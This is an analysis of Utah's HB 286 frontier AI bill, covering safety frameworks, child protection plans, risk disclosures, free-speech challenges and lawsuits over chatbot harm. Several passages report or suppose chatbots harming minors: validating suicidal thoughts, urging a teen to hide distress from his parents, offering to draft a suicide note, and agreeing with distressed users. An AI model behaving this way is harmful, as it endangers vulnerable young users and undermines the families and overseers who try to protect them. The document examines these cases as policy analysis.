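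Anthropic already does better than this, because its policy commits it to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. The company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

The bill does not define "material", and Anthropic's earlier revisions show how much can depend on that word. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor, but someone worried about dishonest employees would probably consider it material.

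The February 2026 version made a much larger change. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risks of its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Some of its strongest commitments now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organization GovAI, is more sympathetic. It favors honesty about constraints over commitments that a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

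HB 286 would have allowed this change as long as Anthropic published it with a justification, even if no one found the justification convincing. Anthropic says California's law ensures that companies can't abandon commitments "quietly", which seems right, but companies can still abandon them openly.

California and Illinois also require companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. Utah's bill set no interval, so companies could have chosen their own.

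### No minimum standard

The bill required thresholds but let each developer choose its own. A company could have set a threshold so high that none of its models would reach it for years, and until then it could have complied with its plan without taking any action.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a similar criticism of California's law, arguing that a company could write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. HB 286 was probably a little stronger, because a plan had to describe in detail how the developer "applies mitigations", and a developer that applied none would have had nothing to describe. But a detailed description of one weak safeguard might have been enough to meet the requirement.

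The plan had to describe how the developer "uses third parties to assess" catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. A company that used no third parties could have argued that the bill required it only to describe its practice, so stating that it used none was enough. The bill gave this argument some support, because the risk summaries had to state only the extent of third-party involvement, which could be zero.

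A court would probably have required some outside assessment, because a company that used none would have struggled to describe how it used them. Similarly, a company could not have satisfied the cybersecurity element by writing that it had no cybersecurity. But the bill does not specify how much outside assessment is required, how often or by whom, so hiring one consultant to examine one risk might have been enough.

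### How good are the published frameworks?

Independent assessments suggest that companies left to write their own frameworks write rather weak ones. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published grades from a panel of experts. The table shows the scores and grades for the five companies that HB 286 would very probably have covered.

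| Developer | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The percentages look worse than the grades partly because Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding benchmark, and few people would expect a young industry to match nuclear power. A more useful comparison is with what AI companies already do. A framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and the best provisions together would reach 75%. Companies could close much of that gap without new science, because governance concerns matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them.

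Many of the weaknesses are in matters HB 286 would have left to the companies. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers likewise found few numerical thresholds. They also criticized OpenAI for letting its leadership override its Safety Advisory Group, and called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company had not defined who makes decisions about them.

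There is less evidence about the documents that companies wrote for California's law. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive than the company's legally binding Frontier Compliance Framework. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence until June 2026, five months after the law took effect, but gave each company a single grade for its frameworks. It found that all five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers.

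Both assessments have limits. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment, so a company could score well with a badly chosen threshold. The Future of Life Institute let its seven reviewers weigh the evidence as they saw fit, and one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which promoted HB 286. Still, the two assessments broadly agree on the ranking and on most of the faults.

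### The audit that Fiefia removed

Cabrera (2026) reports in *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* that when committee members asked whether the bill went too far, Fiefia replied that he had already removed a mandatory third-party audit and the creation of safety protocol standards. Neither version of the bill contains these provisions, so he must have removed them before introducing it. TechNet's representative still called the bill "overly prescriptive".

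Illinois kept its audit requirement. According to Levi and colleagues, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It will check whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including by following its own framework, and will examine the company's internal controls. The auditor must explain every deviation and recommend improvements in a report. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state.

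The main argument for audits is that a state can't enforce a company's promises if it doesn't know when the company breaks them. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that California, which requires no audit, must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Utah would have been in much the same position. Stelling and colleagues add that, without audits, outsiders can't tell a company that does more than it publishes from one that does less.

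One argument against outside audits is that there may not yet be enough qualified and independent auditors. Anthropic's policy describes outside review of its risk reports as "an experiment" because no well-established organizations or procedures exist for it. An auditor that depends on AI companies for its income might also be lenient with them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that its panel did not consider companies' existing external reviewers truly independent. A poor audit could be worse than none if it falsely reassured people.

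A broader objection is that detailed rules quickly become outdated. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This objection applies more to fixed technical standards than to audits, since an auditor can check whatever plan a company currently has. Anthropic already commissions a third-party review of its procedural compliance about once a year, so such an audit is evidently practical for at least one large developer.

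The auditor would have checked only whether a company followed its plan, so even a good audit would not have stopped the company from writing a weak one. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants any federal law to also let agencies set minimum standards. Anthropic (2026) has similarly proposed that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced them, and answer to a government agency with authority to act on the results.

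## The child protection plan

A large frontier developer with a covered chatbot, meaning a widely used one that minors were likely to use, would have had to write, publish and follow a separate child protection plan on the same terms as its public safety plan. The bill measured a catastrophe in casualties and dollars, but a chatbot can badly hurt one child without coming near either threshold, so the drafters needed another way to define harm to children.

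### The test for harm to a minor

Under HB 286, the test is whether a chatbot's behavior toward a minor, "if engaged in by a human," would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

Recklessness falls between intending harm and ordinary carelessness, or negligence. In American criminal law, including Utah's, people are reckless if they knowingly take a serious and unjustifiable risk and their behavior falls far below the care an ordinary person would take. A driver who races past a school at 80 miles an hour because he is late is reckless, even if he hopes not to hit anyone. If he misses the speed limit sign because he is daydreaming, he is only negligent. HB 286 did not define "recklessly", so a court would probably have started from this meaning.

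Intent and awareness are hard to apply to software. A language model produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next, and nobody can point to the moment when it noticed a danger and decided to ignore it. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents families suing AI companies, interprets a ruling against the chatbot company Character.AI as holding that a chatbot's output lacks the human intention that protected speech requires. If HB 286 had required real intent or awareness, a company could have used the same reasoning to argue that its chatbot could have neither. The bill avoided that argument by asking about a hypothetical human instead.

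The bill did not say who this human was. Whether a remark is reckless can depend on what the speaker knows. Telling a girl "you'd look better if you ate less" is much worse if the speaker knows she has an eating disorder. The imaginary person would surely have read the conversation in progress. It is less clear whether he would also have known what the girl wrote three months earlier, if the service stored it, or the company's estimate of her age. Nor did the bill specify whether he had the judgment of a psychiatrist or a classmate. The most sensible reading is probably an ordinary adult who knows everything the chatbot could draw on, but a company's lawyers would have argued for someone who knew less.

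"Severe emotional distress" is a more familiar phrase because courts use it in lawsuits for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In those cases, the plaintiff generally must also show that the conduct was outrageous. HB 286 left that requirement out, so only the words "intentionally or recklessly" would have distinguished cruelty from honest but painful news.

### Two examples

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot over several evenings that he is thinking of hurting himself. The chatbot agrees that it would be a relief and advises him not to tell his parents. That night he injures himself. A person who had read his messages and sent those replies would have known about the danger and added to it, which is at least reckless, so the chatbot's behavior would very probably have met the test.

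Suppose a 14-year-old writes that her best friend has stopped speaking to her and that she has been crying all day. The chatbot replies with a list of tips on hobbies, sleep and drinking enough water. She finds this useless, closes the app and calls her cousin. This would not have come close to meeting the test, because a person who gave the same advice would have been tactless but would not have ignored a serious risk, and the girl came to no harm.

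The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose the girl had also hinted that she did not expect to be around next month, and the chatbot had missed the hint and sent the same tips. A friend who missed it would have been inattentive rather than reckless, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. By that reasoning, the definition would not have covered a chatbot that regularly missed warning signs, although this is one of the most obvious ways a chatbot can fail a child. A state lawyer could have replied that the warning was on the screen and that anyone who read it would have understood. The outcome would have depended on how attentive a reader the court imagined.

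### Risks and incidents

The bill applied this test to both child safety risks and child safety incidents. It defined a risk as a material and foreseeable risk that a developer's foundation model, as part of a covered chatbot the developer operates, will treat a minor in such a way. An incident is a case in which such treatment has already happened. The company would have had to address the risks in its plan and report incidents to the Office within 15 days of discovering them.

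Suppose that before a launch, adult testers posing as teenagers find that a model encourages self-harm in 2 of every 1,000 conversations about feeling low. No minor has taken part, so there has been no incident. But if a million minors each went on to have one such conversation, the same rate would produce about 2,000 dangerous ones:

1,000,000 × 0.002 = 2,000

The company could hardly have called that risk unforeseeable or immaterial.

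An incident also seems to require that the chatbot cause actual harm. If the boy in the first example had ignored the chatbot and gone to his parents, the exchange would probably not have been an incident, unless it distressed him severely. The state would therefore have heard little about near misses, which are often the best warning of more serious harm.

A more puzzling difference is that a child safety risk includes death or injury "as a result of self-harm", but the definition of an incident does not mention self-harm. The law has often treated suicide as a person's own act and not as something another person caused. A company could therefore have argued that the Legislature left self-harm out deliberately, since it had included it in the other definition. A court would probably have rejected that reading because a teenager's suicide inspired the bill. The omission looks like a copying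 accident, since it also appears in the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026), which has nearly the same definitions.

The definitions also cover different models. A risk has to come from the developer's own foundation model, while an incident can involve any model in a covered chatbot. A frontier developer that ran its chatbot on another company's model could therefore have had incidents to report but no child safety risks to plan for.

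### The seven elements

The child protection plan had to describe seven matters in detail. The table sets them beside the ten in the public safety plan.

| What the plan had to describe | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
|---|---|---|
| How the company incorporates standards and industry best practices | Yes | Yes |
| How it assesses the risks | Yes, using capability thresholds | Yes, with no mention of thresholds |
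| How it applies mitigations based on those assessments | Yes | Yes |
| How it uses third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Yes | Yes |
| How it revisits and updates the plan | Yes | Yes |
| How it identifies and responds to incidents | Yes | Yes |
| How internal governance ensures that staff carry out the plan | Yes | Yes |
| How it reviews assessments and mitigations when deciding on deployment or extensive internal use | Yes | No |
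| How it secures unreleased model weights | Yes | No |
| How it manages risks from internal use | Yes | No |

For a chatbot, a mitigation might be showing a crisis line number whenever a user mentions suicide, or alerting a parent. To identify incidents, a company might scan conversations automatically and give families a complaint form. HB 286 mentioned none of these methods and left the choice to the company.

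Two of the omissions make sense, since children do not use a company's unreleased models and the theft of a model's weights has little to do with how the company's own chatbot interacts with children.

The missing deployment review is much harder to explain, because Fiefia blamed a rushed release for the death that inspired the bill. A company would have had to publish a summary of its child safety assessments before putting a new model in its chatbot. But its plan did not have to say whether or how the results affected the decision to release the model. Without thresholds, the plan also did not have to say in advance what result would be bad enough to require action. A plan could therefore have described careful testing and still let the company release a model regardless of the results.

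### What the plan left to the company

According to Cabrera, Fiefia told the committee that the bill had "no content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms." This was accurate. HB 286 did not require a company to check ages, forbid any topic, limit how long a child talked to a chatbot, or restrict features such as memory and humanlike displays of emotion. A company could have treated a 13-year-old the same as an adult, as long as its plan described how it assessed and reduced the resulting risks.

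Without age checks, the bill would have given companies a reason to avoid finding out which users were children. Both definitions apply whenever the user is a minor, whether or not the company knows it, but the reporting deadline ran from the day the company discovered an incident. A company that did not know its users' ages would have discovered few incidents, so it would have had less to report than one that invested in finding out. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes state lawsuits that already accuse OpenAI of failing to take appropriate steps to find out whether users are children.

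Fiefia put his product rules in HB 438, the companion chatbot bill. According to the Better Utah Institute, the final version would have required operators to block content that encouraged suicide, remind minors every three hours that they were talking to an AI, and give parents tools to set time limits or turn off access. The bill's Senate sponsor, Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, told Deseret News (2026) in January that the Senate would probably support it. But senators voted it down in March after opponents warned, according to Citizen Portal, that it might cover education and mental health tools.

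### The death of Adam Raine

Fiefia began his presentation to the committee with Adam's story. *Bill seeks greater accountability from large AI companies on child safety* (Ginos, 2026) gives the fullest account of it, but with the wrong surname. Adam first used the chatbot for homework and later confided in it about depression and thoughts of self-harm. Over several months, Fiefia said, the chatbot claimed to know him better than anyone else did and discouraged him from letting others find out. When Adam worried about how his parents would feel, it offered to help him write a suicide note.

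Fiefia told legislators that OpenAI had rushed out the version Adam used in order to keep up with a competitor, and that Adam's death was preventable. On the House floor, he added that OpenAI had released it two weeks early and had not followed its own safety protocols, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). The alleged protocol violation supported his case for HB 286, which would have made following such protocols a legal duty. But he presented the family's allegations as settled facts, and OpenAI disputes the central one.

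Adam died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to their law firm, Edelson (2026), the complaint alleges that the GPT-4o model made Adam psychologically dependent and validated his suicidal thoughts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported that the complaint also alleges OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm. The claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

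OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides could be right about the transcript, since a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and also say the things that Fiefia quoted. Under HB 286's test, the recommendations would probably not have excused the rest, because we would not excuse a person who told a boy to get help and then encouraged him to hide his distress from his family. Causation is the harder issue, and Adam's earlier history bears directly on it.

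OpenAI gave the court Adam's transcripts under seal. According to OpenAI (2025), the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed, and the company agreed to follow the court's decision on what to make public.

On 3 February 2026, two days before the Utah House put HB 286 on hold, a judge combined the case with eleven others for joint management. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that in July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to at least 50, and that the litigation could last for years.

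By 1 December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. HB 286 would not have settled that dispute, because it would have left existing rights and remedies unchanged.

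### What the lawsuits can and cannot show

One of the 33 suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death in conversations about ancient philosophy and did not end them or alert anyone when the boy wrote about suicide. Eight months before Mathias died, on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI had announced plans to improve its safeguards. If the family's account is right, those safeguards still failed to protect him.

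State governments have made similar accusations. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states, including Utah's neighbors Arizona and Idaho, did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, and emphasize what it told parents. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to one set of allegations than to eight independent investigations.

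Many of the people in these cases were adults. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the original request for coordination concerned deaths, and two of those who died were minors, Adam and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey. The other three were 23, 26 and 48. HB 286's child protection provisions would have had no bearing on the three adults' deaths, even if ChatGPT caused them.

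Lawsuits are also a poor way to measure how often chatbots harm children. The plaintiffs' lawyers put ChatGPT's audience in August 2025 at over 700 million weekly users, about 68 million of them in the United States. Thirty-three suits are few by comparison, but most injured people never sue, and some who do may fail to prove that the chatbot was to blame. A transcript alone cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. To find out, researchers would need to compare distressed teenagers who confided in a chatbot with similar teenagers who did not.

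Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, which opposed the bill, told Deseret News that Fiefia was blaming AI for much deeper mental health problems and relying on "a handful of unrepresentative users". He is right to warn against drawing general conclusions from the worst cases, but this is a weaker argument against HB 286, which would not have banned anything based on those cases and would have required companies to report new ones. Utah would have learned more from even a flawed count of incidents involving the largest chatbots than it could from court filings.

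### TechNet's objection

At the January hearing, Andrew Wood of TechNet argued that the bill "improperly conflates system-level issues" such as child safety with technical requirements for frontier models. He said this made several provisions unworkable. He also called the bill untested and said it went well beyond what California and New York had adopted.

Wood's distinction between a model and a chatbot is real. A model is the trained network, while a chatbot is a system a company builds around it, with instructions, filters, a memory of earlier conversations and perhaps special settings for young users. A model's knowledge of biology largely determines whether it could help someone design a pathogen, but a chatbot's effect on a lonely teenager depends far more on the system around the model. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the ChatGPT cases, for instance, complain about its stored personal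 details and humanlike manner as well as its habit of agreeing with users.

HB 286 put the two kinds of harm in separate sections with separate plans, and it defined child safety risk by how a model behaves as part of a chatbot. It would not have required companies to test for both in the same way, so it confused them less than Wood suggested. But it did mix them up in deciding who was covered, since a company would have needed a child protection plan only if it had also trained an enormous model.

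Wood was right that the bill went further than other states' laws. The frontier laws in California and New York don't require a child protection plan, and neither does the one Illinois passed later. However, Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* lists Illinois with Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah as states where bills combined the two subjects in 2026.

Fiefia acknowledged to the committee that the child protection plan was the more restrictive part of the bill and that other states did not require one. He argued that companies had already committed to safety protocols and that Utah was asking them to post those protocols publicly. This answers the charge that the bill was "overly prescriptive", which fits poorly with a plan whose contents the company would have chosen, but it does not address Cullimore's concern that HB 286 would influence how companies built future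 models, when Utah's policy had been to regulate the effects of existing ones. Fiefia said that the bill "doesn't touch development". It did not regulate development directly, but a company that has to publish its test results has a reason to train its models with those tests in mind.

Utah could have met the stronger part of Wood's objection by taking the approach of Nebraska's bill, which was introduced five days before HB 286. That bill gives the child safety duties to a separate category, the "large chatbot provider", defined as anyone who offers a covered chatbot in the state and has, with affiliates, at least $25 million in annual revenue. The provider need not have trained a model. A company with $40 million in revenue and a popular companion app running on a licensed model would have needed a child protection plan under Nebraska's bill but not under Utah's. TechNet would probably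 not have welcomed this solution, since it would have brought many more companies under the law.

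## Risk summaries before release, false statements and redactions

The two plans would have described how a company tests its models in general. HB 286 would also have required the company to publish summaries of the test results before releasing a model, so outsiders could have compared the plans with what the company did. The company could have withheld sensitive details, but the bill would have prohibited it from misleading the public about the risks.

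### The summaries and what triggered them

A large frontier developer would have had to post summaries on its website of its risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfill its plan. It would have had to do this for child safety risks if it put a new or substantially modified foundation model into its covered chatbot, and for catastrophic risks if it deployed a new or substantially modified frontier model anywhere.

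| What the company does | Child safety summaries | Catastrophic risk summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a new frontier model in its covered chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| Sells a new frontier model only to software companies | No | Yes |
| Puts a new model below the compute threshold in its covered chatbot | Yes | No |
| Uses a new frontier model only internally | No | No |

The child safety trigger depends on a change to the model, so a company could have given its chatbot a long-term memory or a flirtatious persona without publishing anything if the underlying model stayed the same.

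The other gap concerns new services. A chatbot would have become a covered chatbot only when it had a million monthly users, which no service has on its first day. By then its model would no longer have been new, so the company might have published its first child safety summaries only when it next replaced the model.

The summaries had to appear before the release, but the bill did not say how long before, so five minutes would have been enough. With that little notice, parents and researchers could still have read the summaries before deciding whether to use the model, but they would have had no real chance to object to its release.

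### What "deploy" leaves out

The bill defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given primarily for developing or evaluating the model. A company could therefore have sent an unreleased model to an outside laboratory for safety tests without publishing anything first. This exclusion is sensible because the summaries have to report what such tests found.

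The phrase "primary purpose" would have caused arguments about whether limited previews counted as deployments. If a company gave 50 paying customers early access and asked for their comments, that would probably have been a deployment, because the customers would mostly have been using the model. Paying 50 specialists to look for faults probably would not have counted.

The definition of "deploy" covers only frontier models, but the child safety trigger uses "deploying" for any foundation model in a covered chatbot. Read literally, the definition would have exempted the smaller models that many chatbots run on. A court would probably have given "deploying" its ordinary meaning in the trigger, because otherwise the drafters had no reason to write "foundation model". With that reading, it is unclear whether the exclusion for testing would have applied to the smaller models.

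### The company's own test for a "substantially modified" model

Developers often update a model after releasing it, and the bill did not define how large an update had to be to require new summaries. Each company would in effect have written its own test, because both plans had to describe how the company "determines when" its models are modified substantially enough to require new summaries.

Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and wrote in its plans that an update was substantial only if it added at least 10% more compute, or 2 × 10^25 operations. An update that used 5 × 10^24 operations, or 2.5% of the original compute, could make the model much more likely to agree with a distressed user without requiring a new summary under the company's test. A test based on changes in the model's behavior would catch this update, but the bill did not require one.

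A state lawyer could have argued that "substantially modified" has an ordinary meaning that no company's plan can override. That argument might have worked against an absurd test, such as one that no update could ever meet. But a company whose test was merely lenient could have replied that the Legislature told it to explain how it decided whether a model was substantially modified. California, New York and Illinois have the same problem because they use nearly the same clause.

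### How a system card would have measured up

Leading developers already publish much of this information in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model's release. HB 286 did not mention system cards, but a company could have put the four summaries in one. A release without a system card, like Grok 4's, would have violated the bill unless the company had published the summaries elsewhere.

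An imaginary 100-page card might report that the model gave useful help on 3 of 200 dangerous biology questions, or 1.5%, against a company threshold of 5%. It might also name an outside laboratory that tested the model for two weeks, and describe the company's filters and the executive review that its plan requires. This card would probably have satisfied all four items for biological risk, but the company would still have had to summarize any assessments its plan required for cyberattacks and loss of control.

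For child safety, the same card reports only that the model refused 99% of direct requests for methods of self-harm. The company's child protection plan would have determined whether this was enough. If the company had committed to long conversations with testers posing as teenagers, the card would have lacked a summary of the most important assessment. If it had committed only to the refusal test, the card would have covered the first two items, even though a high refusal rate is weak evidence of how the model treats a sad 14-year-old who never asks for a method. The card would also have needed a sentence on outside evaluators.

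### False or misleading statements

Section 105 of the bill would have banned every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold, from making materially false or misleading statements or omissions about catastrophic and child safety risks from its activities, or about how it managed them. Large frontier developers would also have had to be truthful about whether they were following their public safety plans and, if they ran a covered chatbot, their child protection plans. The ban covered only errors that matter, so a wrong date in a footnote would not normally have violated it.

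The ban did not apply to a statement the company made in good faith if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. This exception would not have protected a company that sincerely believed a careless claim.

A company would have violated the ban if its testers got working instructions for growing a pathogen in 30 of 100 attempts and it then announced that its tests "found no significant biological risk". A second company might make the same announcement after thorough tests with outside biologists found nothing. If a student discovered two months later a way of phrasing requests that got past the model's safeguards, the second company's statement would turn out to be wrong, but the exception would have protected it.

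Omissions are a harder case than false statements. A company could publish 12 tests its model passed and leave out a thirteenth that it failed, without writing anything false. HB 286 would clearly have covered this. The enacted laws ban only false or misleading statements, but a lawyer in those states could still argue that the list as a whole misleads readers, and would probably win.

The word "omission" might have made more difference after publication. Once the second company learned of the student's discovery, leaving the old announcement uncorrected on its website could have been a misleading omission. The bill did not separately require companies to correct old statements, so this would have been the state's best argument for requiring a correction.

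But the exception covers only "a statement", while the ban covers omissions too. On a literal reading, a company that accidentally left out a test result would have had no defense, even if it had acted in good faith. A court might have solved this problem by treating the incomplete document as the statement, but adding "or omission" to the exception would have been safer.

### Redactions

The bill would have let a company redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. For example, the company could have reported that a model helped testers with one step of making a nerve agent without identifying the step.

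The developer would have had to describe and justify each redaction in the published version, as far as it could without revealing what it was protecting. A note such as "We removed two sentences naming a chemical, for public safety" would probably have been enough. The developer would also have had to keep the unredacted information for five years from the date of the redaction.

The redaction clause is worded inconsistently. It allows "a frontier developer" to redact, but requires "the large frontier developer" to explain the redaction and keep the original. Read literally, the clause would have let a smaller developer redact without doing either. This would have made little difference, because the bill did not require smaller developers to publish anything. The wording makes more sense in California's law, which does require smaller developers to publish some information, so the Utah drafters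 may have adapted that law's clause without changing every reference.

A larger weakness is that a company could have avoided explaining a redaction by leaving the information out of its summary in the first place. The ban on misleading omissions would have limited this only if someone found out what was missing. The bill gave no outsider a specific right to inspect the unredacted documents, although the attorney general could presumably have obtained them in a lawsuit.

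### How the enacted laws compare

The disclosure rules are nearly identical in California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), New York's (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) and Illinois's (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Utah's bill differed from these laws in several ways.

| Disclosure rule | Utah's bill | California | New York | Illinois |
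|---|---|---|---|---|
| When summaries are due | Before release | Before or at release | Before or at release | Before or at release |
| Child safety summaries | Yes | No | No | No |
| Basic facts about each model, from smaller frontier developers too | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A system card can expressly satisfy the law | Not stated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban expressly covers omissions | Yes | No | No | No |
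| Summaries must be machine-readable | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outside auditor sees unredacted documents | No | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Because of this difference in timing, a developer that posted its system card at release would have complied in the other three states but been late in Utah.

HB 286 would not have required companies to publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. The public would therefore have learned less about a powerful model from a company with little revenue than it would under California's law. Illinois deals best with excessive redaction because it lets auditors see the full documents, though the company may make them read the material on its premises and restrict their notes.

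Illinois's law takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to have a safety framework begins a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law sets no later date for the summaries, so during that year companies would apparently have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, California already requires these companies to have a framework.

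### Is this compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, so a company could have argued that HB 286 unconstitutionally forced it to discuss the dangers of its own products.

The outcome would have depended largely on which test a court applied. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three. Strict scrutiny requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive it. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech and requires a law to directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary. The most lenient test, from the *Zauderer* case, allows the government to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

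Two rulings from 2024 would have helped a company challenging HB 286. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, blocked a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated topics such as hate speech and misinformation. It also blocked a California law that required online services to report on risks to children and what they did about them. It applied strict scrutiny in both cases. It objected to the second law because the reports made businesses "opine on and mitigate the risk" of children seeing harmful content, much as HB 286's child safety summaries would have done.

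More recent rulings have so far gone the other way. xAI sued over a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company called this "a content- and viewpoint-based requirement that triggers and fails strict scrutiny". In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people choose between models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the most lenient test, and found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

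Law360's *X Loses Challenge To NY Social Media Disclosure Law* reported that in August a federal judge in New York threw out X Corp.'s challenge to a law that makes social media companies disclose their content moderation policies. Courts have reached opposite results on laws with much the same subject. Utah is in the Tenth Circuit, which does not have to follow any of these decisions.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company could threaten the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as well. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation told the publication that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low", though his group had joined a brief against the company.

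The general reply to xAI is that disclosure leaves a company free to build what it likes and say what it likes about its product. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), which also joined that brief, calls disclosure the "lightest touch" in AI regulation. The brief adds that xAI can supplement its disclosures with context and has already complied without apparent harm to its business. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that such laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

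HB 286's defenders could also have argued that the state would not have dictated a company's conclusions, because the company would have summarized its own assessments under a plan it had written. The Ninth Circuit suggested in 2024 that a law could require social media companies to disclose their existing policies, but HB 286 went further by requiring a company to write a plan if it had none. The trade secret redactions would have partly addressed another of xAI's complaints, that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation. On vagueness, Bernal thought AB 2013's phrase "high-level summary" was probably clear enough because a list of required contents followed it, and HB 286 also had a list.

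The two kinds of summary would have had different weaknesses. The child safety summaries fit the idea of consumer information well, because a parent choosing a chatbot would want to know how it interacts with children. But they would have required a company to judge what might severely distress a child, and Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. The catastrophic risk summaries would have contained more measurable results, but few customers choose a model by whether it could help a stranger build a weapon, so a court might not have considered these summaries commercial speech.

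The ban on false statements would have been much easier to defend, at least for claims to customers, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. If a court had struck down only the child safety summaries, the bill's severability clause would have kept the rest in force.

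## Reporting safety incidents and internal risks to the state

HB 286 would have required companies to publish summaries of a model's risks when they released it. Large frontier developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state and, every three months, the risks of models they used internally. Those reports would have gone to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a small agency that Utah created for different work.

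### The Office

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy launched in May 2024 under SB 149, according to its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024). It is part of the state's Department of Commerce. The Office's *Meet the Staff* page lists nine people, including a consultant and a legal intern. The director, Zach Boyd, is a mathematician on leave from Brigham Young University.

The staff study how people use AI in Utah and recommend changes to the law. They also run the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's AI Sandbox, in which a company tests a new product under agreed limits while the state relaxes a rule that might hinder the test. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), an agreement lasts up to 12 months and can be extended twice, and the Office audits the company throughout.

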